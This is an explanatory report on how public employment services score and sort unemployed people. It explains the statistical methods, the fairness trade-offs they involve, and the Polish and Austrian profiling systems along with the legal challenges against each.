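# Algorithmic profiling and allocation of unemployed people in public employment services

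## What job centres predict about unemployed people, and why

A public employment service is the state agency that registers unemployed people, advises them and assigns them to programmes. Its offices are job centres, where caseworkers meet unemployed people and decide on their support. Programmes, which economists call "active labour market programmes", are support meant to speed a return to work, such as coaching, training or a wage subsidy. Many of these agencies also handle unemployment benefit, though the mix differs from country to country. In 2026, the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) and two partner organisations compared nearly 80 countries and found that only 38% provided the full range of income support and programmes.

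Since the 1990s, employment agencies have increasingly used statistics to decide whom to help first. Profiling is the prediction of a person's chance of finding work, or risk of long unemployment, from recorded characteristics such as age, schooling and past jobs. A profiling model gives each person a risk score, which the agency usually converts into a category using cut-offs. Some models are simple enough to print, but with black-box models, neither caseworkers nor the people being profiled can follow how a person's data leads to the result. A black-box model may predict better, but people can read, check and challenge a short rule, meaning an assignment rule that fits on a page, such as a decision tree with two or three questions. Much of the dispute about profiling concerns how much accuracy an agency loses by choosing a readable model, and whether the readability justifies that loss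 for the people being sorted.

### More clients than caseworkers can see

Agencies sort unemployed people because they cannot serve them all properly. *(in) Accuracy in Algorithmic Profiling of the Unemployed* (Gallagher and Griffin, 2023) reports that caseworkers in the European Union look after about 150 people each on average, while the International Labour Organization recommends 100. The OECD's *Digital solutions for vulnerable jobseekers* puts the Greek average at 665 in May 2024, and the World Bank's *AI in public employment services* reports that more than half of Greek jobseekers never meet a caseworker. Programmes for unemployed people cost up to 0.6% of GDP in some countries, yet a review of 200 evaluations, cited by Gallagher and Griffin, found average short-run effects close to zero. Some people may still gain a good deal while others gain nothing, so it matters who gets the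 places.

An agency in this position can give everyone less help, help people in order of arrival, or choose whom to help. Desiere, Langenbucher and Struyven (2019) compare OECD countries (mostly rich states) in *Statistical profiling in public employment services* and distinguish three ways of choosing.

One way is to leave the prediction to the caseworker. In Germany, at the time of that comparison, a caseworker classed each person as easy or hard to place after an interview of about an hour. These interviews take time, and caseworkers are not especially good forecasters. In a pilot in the Swiss canton of Fribourg, they estimated after the first interview how long each person would stay unemployed. Their estimates were too short on average and clustered in the middle of the range, at 150 to 200 days. A statistical model had the same faults to a lesser degree and was right in about 60% of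 cases. The comparison between the caseworkers and the model is imperfect because the data on actual unemployment stopped at 150 days, so the researchers had to estimate longer spells.

Eligibility rules are quicker to apply and easy to understand. Until October 2018, the Flemish agency, VDAB, aimed to reach people under 25 within four months of registration and everyone else within twelve. But because the rule reflected political priorities as well as risk, a 55-year-old was less likely to get a caseworker's support than a young person with the same schooling, despite having worse prospects.

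Statistical prediction weighs many characteristics at once, costs less than an interview, and can replace crude age limits. Agencies mix the methods. The Dutch score determines how soon a person gets a first interview, but under a simple rule everyone gets one within six months. Agencies also differ in how much freedom they give caseworkers to depart from the tool's recommendation. In 2019, Ireland and the United States used the score to direct people to services automatically, while Swedish and Danish caseworkers could ignore it. A caseworker's decision to depart from the recommendation is called an override.

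### From old records to a category

Analysts build a profiling model from the records of people who registered in past years, where the agency knows what happened to them afterwards. They first choose the outcome to predict. In Flanders it was unemployment beyond six months, in the Netherlands and Italy unemployment beyond twelve months, and in the United States using up a 26-week benefit entitlement. Austria and Ireland count moves into employment rather than exits from the register, because a person who leaves the register may have given up looking for work.

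The number of characteristics used varies between tools. The developers of the Dutch tool began with 550 candidate items and cut them to 20, nearly all of them answers to an online questionnaire. The OECD reports that VDAB's model uses more than 400.

The most common technique for linking characteristics to outcomes is logistic regression. Each characteristic gets a weight, positive if people who had it found work more often and negative if they found it less often. The model adds up the weights that apply to a new person and converts the sum z into a chance between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). In an invented example, everyone starts at 0.2, being over 50 subtracts 0.8 and steady recent work adds 0.5. A person over 50 with steady work then has z = −0.1 and a chance of 47.5%. The same person at 40 has z = 0.7 and a chance of 67%. Fitting the model means finding the weights that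 make the outcomes in the old records most probable. The result is a list of weights, which an agency can publish. The weakness is that each weight is the same for everybody, so being over 50 lowers z as much for a surgeon as for a welder, unless the analysts add a separate term for the combination of age and occupation.

A random forest is built from decision trees. A tree is a series of yes-or-no questions (over 50? in work last year?) that sorts past records into small groups, each with its own share of people who found work. One tree is easy to read but unstable, since slightly different records can produce different questions. The computer therefore builds hundreds of trees, each from a random draw of the records, and considers only a few randomly chosen characteristics at each split. It then runs a new person's record through every tree and averages the results. The forest can capture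 combinations that nobody specified in advance, such as age mattering a great deal for welders and hardly at all for surgeons. But it has no list of weights for the characteristics, and nobody can follow one person through hundreds of trees.

Either kind of model needs to be tested on people whose records were not used to fit it, because a model with enough characteristics can describe every past case perfectly and still fail on the next one. *Statistical profiling of unemployed jobseekers* (Van Landeghem, Desiere and Struyven, 2021) gives the example of a woman aged 34 and three months, with two children, on a particular street, who stays unemployed for a long time. The next year, a woman with exactly the same characteristics finds a job immediately. Machine-learning methods such as random forests include safeguards against this overfitting, but they are not always worth the added complexity.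 Desiere and colleagues report that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions and VDAB both tested different kinds of model and found that the choice made little difference to accuracy. They think the quality of the data matters much more.

The models only produce a score, so someone has to decide where to set the cutoffs. VDAB labels people red if their estimated chance of finding work within six months is below 35%, orange from 35% to 49.9%, yellow from 50% to 64.9% and green from 65%. Black is for people with too little data to score. The red and black groups get support first, and the rest get it as capacity allows. Kentucky's model ranks benefit claimants in twenty equal bands, and the state calls in the riskiest band for mandatory training, then the next, until the money runs out. Whether a claimant counts as high risk therefore depends partly on the state's budget and on who else has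 lost a job.

### The arguments for scoring people, and against

Agencies defend profiling mainly as a way to help people early. Long unemployment itself damages a person's prospects, and a score at registration lets an agency start helping at once instead of waiting a year to see who is in trouble. Scoring is also meant to make treatment more equal, since two people with the same record get the same score whatever their job centre or caseworker. And it should reduce what economists call deadweight, which is spending on people who would have found a job anyway. There is little evidence that profiling delivers these benefits. *Predictive Algorithms in the Delivery of Public Employment Services* (Körtner and Bonoli, 2021) cites an American evaluation in which profiling shortened the time people spent on benefit, and a pilot in Fribourg in which it sped up exits from unemployment among people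 whose prospects the model had rated higher than their caseworker did. Most other projects published no effects on employment.

One objection to profiling is that the models are opaque. Australia chose not to publish the statistical model behind its profiling tool, which annoyed caseworkers, though publishing a black-box model would not help much anyway. Errors may also fall more heavily on some groups than on others, as the figures below show. Caseworkers fear losing their discretion, and with it the chance to use what they observe but the records don't show. "I deal with people, not statistics", one Canadian caseworker said of an early system, in a study that Körtner and Bonoli quote. The most fundamental objection is that a model judges people by their group. If migrants find work more slowly on average, each migrant gets a lower predicted chance, including those who would have found a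 job quickly. Desiere and colleagues concede that this is inherent in the method. Dropping the characteristic from the model helps only in part, because schooling or postcode can stand in for it. They also point out that caseworkers and eligibility rules judge by group as well, and that bias is harder to detect in a caseworker's decisions than in a model whose inputs are on record.

### Need or effect

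A risk score does not show whether a programme would do any good. That depends on the programme effect: how much the programme changes a person's chance of work, compared with not taking part. Someone may be at high risk and gain nothing from a coaching course, while someone at moderate risk needs only a push. An agency can therefore follow needs-based allocation, which gives places first to those least likely to find work unaided, or efficient allocation, which gives places first to those whose chance of work the programme raises most. One rule covers both and everything in between, and researchers studying Swedish job centres have used it. Help person i if

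a(1 − y) + (1 − a)g > s

Here y is the person's chance of finding work without help, so 1 − y measures need, and g is the programme effect. The weight on need, a, runs from 0, where only the programme effect counts, to 1, where only need counts. The agency sets the threshold s so that the number of people above it matches the number of places.

Suppose there are two places and four people.

| Person | Chance of work unaided (y) | Need (1 − y) | Programme effect (g) |
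|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| D | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.08 |

Ranking by risk selects A and D, for an expected gain of 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.10 jobs. Ranking by effect selects B and D, for an expected gain of 0.18. Choosing two people at random would gain 0.12 on average, so in this example ranking by risk creates fewer jobs than random selection.

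D gets a place at any value of a, so A and B compete for the other. A's need is greater by 0.25 and B's effect is greater by 0.08, so the two tie when 0.25a = 0.08(1 − a), at a of about 0.24. Above that, A gets the place. The tie falls far below 0.5 because need varies much more from person to person than programme effects do. An official who set a at 0.5 as a compromise would get the same list as ranking by need alone.

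Real programmes can behave like this one. STICERD's *VOXEU Column by Johannes Spinnewijn and co-authors* (2026), a notice from a research centre at the London School of Economics, reports that Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn found that job-search counselling speeds up the return to work but does little for the people most likely to stay unemployed for long. They favour combining predictions of risk with predictions of who responds, and they call for different support for the hardest to help. This does not settle what a should be, because one can still argue that A has the stronger claim as a matter of fairness, even though the place would do little to get A a job.

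Agencies also predict risk more often than effect because effect is harder to estimate. They can eventually see whether a person stayed unemployed, but nobody can observe the same person both with and without the programme, so analysts have to infer g by comparing similar people who did and did not take part. An early Canadian system tended to recommend the same programme to most people, and different versions of its model gave very different recommendations, so Canada dropped it. Estimates of y also have a flaw, because past records include people whom the agency helped, and a model fitted to those records predicts the chance of work with the usual help included.

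### Who bears the mistakes

With any cut-off, the tool flags as high risk some people who would soon have found work, and misses some who go on to long unemployment. The false positive rate is the share wrongly flagged among people who would soon have found work. Two groups can have similar overall accuracy but quite different false positive rates, as in this invented case.

| | Group X | Group Y |
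|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Stay unemployed | 20 | 50 |
| Flagged as high risk | 20 | 50 |
| Right flags | 10 | 38 |
| Wrong flags | 10 | 12 |
| Missed | 10 | 12 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 76% |
| False positive rate | 10 of 80, or 12.5% | 12 of 50, or 24% |

Among people who would have found work soon, members of Y are nearly twice as likely as members of X to be wrongly flagged. But flags are right more often in Y (76% of the time, against 50% in X), and the tool misses fewer of Y's long-term unemployed (24%, against half of X's).

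Better tuning cannot remove all these differences. Suppose the agency adjusts the tool so that, in each group, it identifies half of the future long-term unemployed and half of its flags are correct. The false positive rate in X stays at 12.5%. In Y, the tool now correctly flags 25 people and wrongly flags 25 of the 50 who would have found work, a false positive rate of 50%. Körtner and Bonoli state the general result that many common measures of fairness cannot hold at once unless the groups have the same underlying rate of unemployment or the predictions are perfect.

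Which group is worse off depends on what a flag does. If it brings a place in a useful programme, the wrongly flagged members of Y get help they did not need, and the people harmed are those the tool missed, so X comes off worse. If a flag withdraws help, Y comes off worse. An agency might decide that its programmes do little for the highest-risk group and spend the money on the middle, and by 2019 both the United States and Austria had shifted support in that direction. Where that shift leaves the highest-risk group with less, people wrongly flagged lose support they could have used, and this happens to members of Y at twice the rate. A flag can also both help and harm the same person. A high-risk label may bring stricter demands along with coaching, and Körtner and Bonoli point to research suggesting that employers can take participation in too many programmes as a bad sign.

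### From an American law to thirteen countries

National profiling began in the United States. A 1993 law required states to identify the benefit claimants most likely to exhaust their entitlement and refer them to compulsory re-employment services, under a scheme called Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services. Most states built simple models from a few facts such as occupation, education, benefit history and county. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office found that most states did not update their models regularly. Their accuracy was low. Van Landeghem and colleagues report that the best state models scored about 0.25 and the worst less than 0.1, on a scale where 0 is no better than a lottery and 1 is perfect. Australia was using a national score by 1998, and Denmark and Germany followed in the mid-2000s. Britain tested a model but rejected it because of doubts about its accuracy.

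Gallagher and Griffin counted thirteen OECD countries with statistical profiling by 2023, each using a different system. Other counts are higher because they include more kinds of tools. In the OECD's spring 2023 survey, 78% of agencies used some kind of profiling tool, including rule-based questionnaires like the Greek one, and roughly one in six had a tool that runs on AI. The European Commission (2026) found that 63% of European agencies report using AI for profiling or matching, but matching people to vacancies is a separate task from profiling.

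It is harder to find out how well the tools work. Agencies report accuracy rates from 60% to 86%, but Gallagher and Griffin found none that came with an explanation of the method, such as error rates, the sample or the time frame. They suspect that many of the figures give only the share of future long-term unemployed people whom the tool catches, and leave out false alarms. Their main illustration is the British test, which followed 1,085 people for twelve months, 91 of whom became long-term unemployed. When the tool flagged the top 8% of scores, 29 flags were right and 58 were wrong. When it flagged the top 30%, it caught 64 of the 91, which an agency could advertise as 70% accuracy, but it also wrongly flagged 262 other people, about four for every correct flag.

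They call such a tool operationally useless, which seems too harsh, since picking 326 people at random would have caught only about 27 of the 91. But they are right to object to single percentages. The British tool sorted 89% of all people correctly at the stricter cut-off and 73% at the looser one, while flagging nobody would have been correct for 92%. The OECD reports that 95% of the predictions from Estonia's current tool are correct, but that figure means little without knowing how accurate flagging nobody would be there.

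For *Opportunities of AI within PES processes and services*, Pieterson (2025) interviewed 11 European public employment agencies about 34 applications of AI and advanced analytics. Profiling was the most common use. The agencies were pleased with the results, but mostly based on qualitative impressions, and Pieterson found few if any complete evaluations that tied the investment to an agency's goals.

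A more useful test compares a model with simpler ways of flagging the same number of people. Van Landeghem and colleagues present one from Flanders, in which each method marked 33.8% of new jobseekers as high risk. A lottery got 50.2% right, a rule that flagged people with low education got 58.0%, and VDAB's statistical model got 66.0%. The education rule therefore achieved about half of the model's improvement over the lottery.

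## Poland: three profiles from a computer-scored interview

From May 2014 until June 2019, Polish job centres interviewed every registered unemployed person. Software scored the answers, and the score placed the person in one of three "profiles of assistance", which determined the programmes they could use. Poland built this tool without records of who had found work, which the Flemish, Dutch and American models are based on.

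The labour ministry began work on the reform in 2012, when registered unemployment stood at 13.4%, or more than two million people. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, reconstructed the design from internal documents and interviews with twelve people who took part. They report that fewer than 13% of registered people got a place on any programme in 2011, although about 90% belonged to groups with legal priority. The priority rules therefore did little to narrow the choice, and caseworkers decided who got a place. The ministry could not tell them how to choose, because county governments had run the job centres since 2000, but it could propose laws and it supplied the software. According to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, supporters of the reform presented it as a way to assess people uniformly across the country and spend programme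 money rationally.

Registration also brought free public health insurance, while only 17% of registered people drew unemployment benefit. Job centres had long complained that some people registered to get the insurance and were neither willing nor able to work. The ministry had tried to separate insurance from registration, but the finance ministry would not agree.

### How answers became points

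Poland's Constitutional Tribunal (Trybunał Konstytucyjny) described the interview in detail in the judgment that later led to the system's end, *Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r. Sygn. akt K 53/16* (2018). The questionnaire had 24 questions. The software filled in eight answers from the registration record: age, sex, education, recent work experience, foreign languages, disability, time out of work and past refusals of help. The caseworker asked the other 16 questions. People replied in their own words, and the caseworker ticked the nearest option on a closed list. Twenty-one of the 24 questions allowed only one answer.

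Twelve questions measured "distance from the labour market", meaning obstacles such as low education, long unemployment or a home far from employers. Eleven measured "readiness to enter or return to the labour market". They covered how people looked for work, why they had registered, how often they were willing to contact the job centre, and whether they would rather take a job at the minimum wage or stay unemployed. One question, about what made it hard to take a job, counted towards both.

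Each answer, or combination of answers, earned between 0 and 8 points, and more points meant lower "employability". The software added up the points on each dimension, multiplied them by fixed coefficients and compared the result with cut-offs. Low education, long unemployment, not looking for work and registering to claim social assistance earned the most points.

Some of the readiness questions penalised people for using their legal rights. One asked for the main reason for registering, and the designers treated health insurance or benefits as a sign of low employability. Someone who wanted both insurance and a job had to pick one. Another asked what the person would do to improve their chances of finding work. The options included moving house, working abroad and working without a contract, which is illegal, and the ministry's handbook for caseworkers treated every answer except "I'm not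 prepared to do anything" as a good sign.

Officials and staff from eight job centres agreed on the questions and the first version of the points through discussion. After a pilot in 24 job centres in 2013, a statistician adjusted the formula to put 20% of people in profile I, 60% in profile II and 20% in profile III. In 2015 the ministry changed the target to 15%, 70% and 15% without telling parliament or the public. It estimated in its own documents that the change would affect more than a tenth of unemployed people, "a group of hundreds of thousands".

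*Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?"), by Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, examined the statistical basis of the profiles. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur's summary of the result, nobody had analysed whether the profiles matched people's needs or tried to estimate their chances of work. The Polish total score was therefore not a risk score like VDAB's, and its accuracy could not be checked because it did not predict an outcome, such as work within six months.

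### What each profile opened and closed

| Profile | Meant for | Help available | Share, 2014–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Independent, active people | Job offers; in justified cases also counselling, training, vouchers or start-up money | Very few |
| II | People who needed intensive support | Everything the job centre offered, except the Activation and Integration Programme | About 70% |
| III | People furthest from work | The Activation and Integration Programme (group counselling, workshops, support groups), special programmes, supported jobs; counselling in justified cases | About 30% |

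The formula produced a split far from the planned one. Profile III was about twice as large as the 2015 target, and profile I was almost empty. Niklas, a lawyer who studied the system, put the shares at 2% for profile I, 65% for profile II and 33% for profile III.

People in profile II had access to most programmes but faced stricter duties, and they could lose all their entitlements if they failed to co-operate. People in profile III had no duty to look for work and no right to the regular programmes. The programmes still open to them by law were mostly unavailable in practice. The Supreme Audit Office later found that municipalities had little interest in working with the job centres to run the Activation and Integration Programme, special programmes or supported jobs.

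The profile was also meant for two very different groups: people at risk of social exclusion, who needed the most support, and people whom officials suspected of working off the books and not wanting a job. The ministry's handbook described people in the profile as barely interested in help. Anyone it described wrongly missed out on training or a subsidised job. False positives do the most harm when a high-risk flag withdraws help, as it did here.

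One such case reached the administrative court in Poznań. A job centre refused a woman a grant for further study because it had put her in profile III four months earlier, and only people in profile II were eligible. In September 2016 the court overturned the refusal. It held that profiling must not be automatic or rest on a single questionnaire, and told the authorities to assess her needs and abilities as a whole.

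### Secret scoring and strategic answers

The ministry published neither the questionnaire nor the handbook. In August 2014 a state secretary told a member of parliament that people would otherwise learn the answers and distort the results. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that caseworkers were advised to keep the questions and answer options out of the unemployed person's sight.

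The worry had some basis, since a caseworker cannot check why somebody registered or how far they would commute. But the secrecy also made a simple formula as opaque to the people it sorted as a black-box model would have been. The formula added up points, and the whole scheme would have fitted on a few pages that most people could have followed. Because nobody outside could see it, two researchers mistook it for artificial intelligence.

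The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish watchdog organisation, first obtained the interview questions, and then the scoring after a Warsaw court ruled in April 2016 that the formula was public information. In October 2015 the foundation had published *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland*, by Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, who used statistics from 100 job centres as well as interviews. In its summary of the report, the Panoptykon Foundation (2016) objected mainly to the lack of transparency and to criteria, such as disability and place of residence, that it considered discriminatory.

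The ministry's handbook let the caseworker make the final decision on a profile, but an override required a detailed written justification. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur put the share of profiles overridden at below 4%. Figures that Panoptykon collected from 35 job centres in 2015 show that practice varied widely between offices. In some, caseworkers changed profiles fairly often and on their own initiative, while in others they almost never did, or did so only when the unemployed person asked in writing. Even offices with similar numbers of clients differed a good deal.

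The low override rate probably understates how much caseworkers intervened. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur report that caseworkers sometimes chose answers to influence the profile, and entering a different answer required no written justification. The ministry had worried that unemployed people would answer strategically, but caseworkers were better placed to do so because they saw the options, entered the answers and could learn from one interview to the next which answers led to which profiles. The handbook dealt only with dishonesty by the client, advising caseworkers on what to do if a person had "answered insincerely".

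The closed list also left people with little control over their own answers. In another Poznań case, decided in October 2015, a man refused to co-operate further because, he said, the form recorded the caseworker's answers, not his. The court had a printout of the questionnaire and a recording of the interview. It found that he had persistently refused to answer questions and upheld the loss of his unemployed status.

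### The ministry's defence

Adam Bodnar, then Poland's human rights commissioner (Rzecznik Praw Obywatelskich, 2016), challenged the system before the Constitutional Tribunal in December 2016. He objected that people had no adequate way to appeal against a profile and that the statute left the minister to decide what personal data job centres would collect.

The ministry replied that profiling made help more effective and public spending more efficient. It argued that job centres had collected most of the information for years and the questionnaire only organised it. In its view, profiles were not a matter for the courts because they came from conversations that nobody had recorded. It added that using the job centre was voluntary, and anyone unhappy with a profile could ask for a new one or give up the help.

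The last point was weak because a person who refused profiling lost unemployed status, and the health insurance that came with it, for 120 days the first time, 180 the second and 270 after that. The rules also gave no clear basis for the right to ask for a new profile. The point about existing data was true only of the distance questions, since most of the readiness factors were new.

The ministry also had little support. The speaker of the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, and the prosecutor general defended the lack of a separate appeal but agreed that the statute gave the minister too much discretion. The data protection inspector agreed with the commissioner about the statute and added that the consent was not voluntary.

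### What the Tribunal decided

On 6 June 2018 the Tribunal unanimously struck down one provision, which let the minister set by regulation how job centres would determine a profile. Under the Polish constitution, the state can require people to disclose information about themselves only on the basis of a statute, and a statute must set the principles and procedure for collecting it. The employment statute named the parties to profiling, its timing and its result, but it did not list the data that job centres could collect or give rules for scoring, correcting or sharing them. These details were in the regulation, the questionnaire and the handbook.

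The clause also gave the minister too little guidance on the content of the rules, which a Polish statute must provide when it delegates rule-making. The only guidance was to bear in mind "increasing the chances" of the unemployed person. The judges pointed out that this would not have stopped a minister from adding questions about appearance, race or religion, which also affect who gets hired. They rejected the appeal to efficiency because the constitution does not permit limits on rights for that reason.

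The commissioner lost on the question of appeal. The Tribunal held that the constitution does not guarantee a right to any particular help from a job centre, and that a profile is a step towards a decision, not a decision. People could contest it later, when the job centre refused them a programme or removed them from the register, as the woman in Poznań had done. That remedy works only for people who apply for help that their profile rules out. A person in profile III who accepted the profile and did not apply would have no refusal to challenge.

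The Tribunal's ruling confirmed an argument that the Panoptykon Foundation (2014) had made before parliament passed the law, that a statute must set the conditions for processing people's data. The ruling was not based on campaigners' objections to the secrecy, the lack of an appeal and the exclusion of people in profile III. The Tribunal never considered whether the scoring was sensible or whether it was fair to close most programmes to the people with the worst prospects. Parliament could have copied the list of data into the statute and kept the three profiles.

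The Trybunał Konstytucyjny's *Postanowienie z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r. Sygn. akt S 3/18* (2018) contains non-binding remarks to parliament and the minister about further faults. These included the harsh penalty for refusing, the use of disability data without explicit consent, and the lack of rules on how long job centres could keep the answers. The remarks also called for the statute to settle whether a caseworker could change the computer's result, since until then only the handbook allowed it.

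### After the profiles

The Tribunal gave parliament twelve months to write new rules. The government chose instead to abolish profiling from 14 June 2019, the day before the clause lapsed. In the memorandum to the bill, published by the Sejm, it cited the ruling and a 2016 survey of 327 job centres. Of these, 44.6% said that profiling did not help them direct support better, 21.4% could not tell, and 87.8% wanted changes to the help available under each profile. The government also cited the audit office's finding that, in most of the job centres it inspected, people had trouble understanding some of the questions and so could end up in the wrong profile. The memorandum does not compare how many people found work with and without profiling.

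The individual action plan, which job centres already used alongside the profiles, replaced them. A caseworker draws up the plan, taking into account the person's education, experience and ability to work, and can again choose from every programme. According to Flaszyńska (2020), the plan must be ready within 60 days, followed by contact at least every 60 days, which can be by phone or email. This returned the choice to caseworkers, whose differing criteria the ministry had set out to control.

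Poland still needed some form of profiling, at least formally, because the European Union was planning to make "profiling of jobseekers and assessment of their needs" a condition for funding in 2021–2027. The draft European regulation did not define profiling, so the government reasoned that the revised action plan would meet the condition.

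## Austria: a published formula and the case against it

Austria's public employment agency, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), built its tool from the records of past clients and published a formula with its weights. Poland's ministry, by contrast, did not base its scoring on job histories and kept the points secret until a court intervened. AMS announced its tool, the Labour Market Opportunities Assistance System (AMAS), in October 2018. Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter (2018) described the method in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* on behalf of Synthesis Forschung, the Vienna research firm that had developed it.

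Austria's public employment service (AMS) was short of money. Unemployment had risen from 6.7% in 2011 to 9.1% in 2015, according to training slides for caseworkers (Marte-Huainigg, 2020), and the budget had not kept pace. After a test phase, the AMS planned to make its profiling system, AMAS, compulsory for caseworkers from January 2021. The data protection authority banned AMAS in August 2020. A court annulled the ban five years later, but by then the AMS had deleted the system. Its effect on employment is therefore unknown, and the evidence concerns its design and forecasts.

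### Two forecasts and three groups

Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), listed ten kinds of input: age group, sex, citizenship group, education, health impairment, care duties, occupational group, previous career, the regional labour market, and how long the person had been registered. Previous career combines four facts about the past four years: how much of the time the person worked, in how many of the years they registered as unemployed, whether any spell lasted 180 days or more, and which programmes they joined. The regional input compares new registrations with job starts in the area of the person's job centre. Unlike Poland's system, Austria's did not score an interview, because the AMS already held all of this data.

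The model estimated each person's chance of getting at least 90 days of unsubsidised work in the next seven months (the short-term forecast) and at least 180 days in the next two years (the long-term forecast). People with a short-term chance above 66% went into the high group, and people with a long-term chance below 25% went into the low group. Everyone else went into the medium group, which was meant to receive most of the support.

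The AMS made some exceptions by hand. It always put under-18s in the medium group, because the law requires them to be in education or training, and never put anyone under 25 in the low group. Anyone with a firm job offer went into the high group.

### What the weights do

Holl and colleagues published one equation, which estimates the short-term chance at registration for people with a complete four-year record. It is a logistic regression with a constant and 22 weights. The table starts with an Austrian man under 30 who has no more than compulsory schooling, works in services and lives in the best type of district. He has worked at least three-quarters of the past four years and has not registered as unemployed in that time. His z is 0.10, which converts to a chance of 52%. Each row changes one thing about him, except where noted.

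| Change | Weight | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | −0.14 | 49% |
| Woman with care duties | −0.14 and −0.15 | 45% |
| Aged 30 to 49 | −0.13 | 49% |
| Aged 50 or over | −0.70 | 35% |
| Impaired health | −0.67 | 36% |
| Citizen of another EU country | +0.16 | 56% |
| Citizen of a non-EU country | −0.05 | 51% |
| Apprenticeship or vocational school | +0.28 | 59% |
| Upper secondary diploma or degree | +0.01 | 53% |
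| Production job | +0.17 | 57% |
| District of the fourth type | −0.83 | 33% |
| Worked less than three-quarters of the past four years | −0.74 | 35% |
| Registered as unemployed in one of those years | +0.65 | 68% |
| Registered in three or four of those years | +1.98 | 89% |

The largest weight is for frequent past registration, not for sex, age or health. It raises the score, perhaps because workers in seasonal trades sign on every year and go back to the same jobs. Past participation in a programme lowers the score by 0.21 to 0.57, but this does not mean that programmes do harm, since caseworkers may have sent people there because their prospects were poor.

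The care weight applies only to women. AMS's *Beurteilung Arbeitsuchender mithilfe eines Algorithmus* (2019), a reply to questions from Austria's Ombud for Equal Treatment, explains that in the agency's regressions, care duties affected the job prospects of unemployed women but not of unemployed men.

Three hypothetical shop assistants are all 35, Austrian and in good health, and each has an apprenticeship and a steady work record. They live in the best type of district, and each has registered as unemployed once in the past four years, briefly and without joining a programme. They differ only in sex and care duties.

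| | z | Chance | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, with or without care duties | 0.90 | 71% | High |
| Woman without care duties | 0.76 | 68% | High |
| Woman with care duties | 0.61 | 65% | Medium |

A mother scores six points lower than a father with the same children and record. This puts her below the 66% line, in the group that was to get the most support, while he is in the group that was to get the least. The published formula only determines who falls on which side of that line. The line between the medium and low groups, where a deduction could mean a person lost support, depended on the long-term forecast, whose weights the 2018 paper does not give.

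### Spending on the middle

The agency's main argument was efficiency. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that its head, Johannes Kopf, said after the final ruling that the AMS had wanted to step in faster and get more people into work. The AMS told the ombud that long courses for people with high chances of finding work were a poor use of money because they tended to prolong unemployment. It also held that expensive programmes did little for people with low chances. The aim was efficient allocation, but AMAS only forecast who would find work and did not estimate programme effects. The AMS assumed from experience that programmes work best for people with middling chances.

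*Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) examines eight official and company documents about AMAS and argues that austerity was built into its categories. Austria's Court of Auditors had pressed the agency to become more efficient while unemployment was rising, and by 2019 the labour ministry expected the system to bring "potential savings regarding personnel and resources". The aim had shifted from serving more people with the same budget to making cuts possible. The paper also quotes Austria's Ombudsman Board, which pointed out that if the bleak forecasts for the low group had proved correct, the agency's support had not improved those people's chances.

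AMS guidance for caseworkers supports part of the charge. According to the guidance, outside providers would take over the intensive support of the low group so that caseworkers had more time for the medium group and for job placement. In its reply to the ombud, the agency called this a better offer. People in the low group could choose between a caseworker and an outside provider, who would give them at least twice as much attention. Wage subsidies would be larger for people with lower chances, and older, disabled and long-term unemployed people would keep the money reserved for them. Women would keep their special programmes, although the minister no longer insisted that they receive half of the funding.

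So the low group would not simply have been abandoned, but a low score could still have limited their options. In its letter, the AMS asked whether it should send someone to a subsidised job, under threat of sanctions, when the algorithm's forecast, the caseworker's judgement and perhaps the person's own view were that it would not help them back to work. The ombudsman wanted people to have a free choice in such cases, but the AMS answered that the law did not allow one. If a programme would help someone back to work, the offer was binding, and if it would not, the AMS had no authority to pay for it. On that reading, if a caseworker accepted a poor forecast, the AMS could lose the legal basis for funding a place the person wanted.

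### Whether describing a biased market is biased

The public argument was mostly about the formula's negative weight for women. Kayser-Bril (2019), in *Austria’s employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem*, an article for the watchdog AlgorithmWatch, objected that the system gave lower scores to women and disabled people and was very likely illegal. The AMS replied that the weights described the "harsh reality" of the labour market. In a letter to the digital rights group epicenter.works, the AMS (2019) acknowledged that the system would also contain the prejudices and clichés of the real market. It argued that leaving them out would distort the results, and said it had programmes to counter the disadvantages themselves.

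Its example was a man of 52 who loses his job after a breakdown in his health and can no longer practise his graduate profession. If the model ignored his age and illness, he would seem to have excellent prospects, and he would hardly feel that the agency took him seriously. The published weights do not quite support the claim about excellent prospects. A graduate with a steady career and no earlier registration gets 53%, a medium chance, without the deductions for age and health, and 22% with them. Still, a model without age and health would put his chance far too high, and an agency that relied on it would not see how much help he needed.

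Allhutter and colleagues replied that the model's forecasts could help make themselves true. If disadvantaged groups land in the low group more often and get less support, fewer of them find work, and the agency then re-estimates the weights from those results. They also pointed out that describing the market involves choices. The AMS was allowed to collect data on how employers recruit and hire but left them out of the model, so a refusal to hire older people appears as a deduction from the older person's score. Women lose the same 0.14 even in trades that prefer to hire them.

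They also objected that the formula adds up separate deductions, when the disadvantage of being an older migrant woman is not the sum of three disadvantages. The AMS told the ombud that it had checked outcomes for 29,000 combinations of characteristics that occur in practice, out of 81,000 possible ones. It said it included combined effects in the model only where they appeared in the labour market, but outsiders could not check these claims.

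*Können Algorithmen diskriminieren?* (Fröhlich and Spiecker, 2019) uses the Austrian case to explain that a ban on discrimination in German law applies to disadvantageous treatment. The ban therefore covers the decision someone makes using a forecast, but not the forecast itself. This distinction is useful because the same deduction from a person's score can lead to them getting help or losing it. Holl and colleagues give the shares of people in the high and low groups at registration, for those with complete records, and the medium share is the remainder.

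| | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 39% | 58% | 3% |
| Women | 21% | 74% | 5% |

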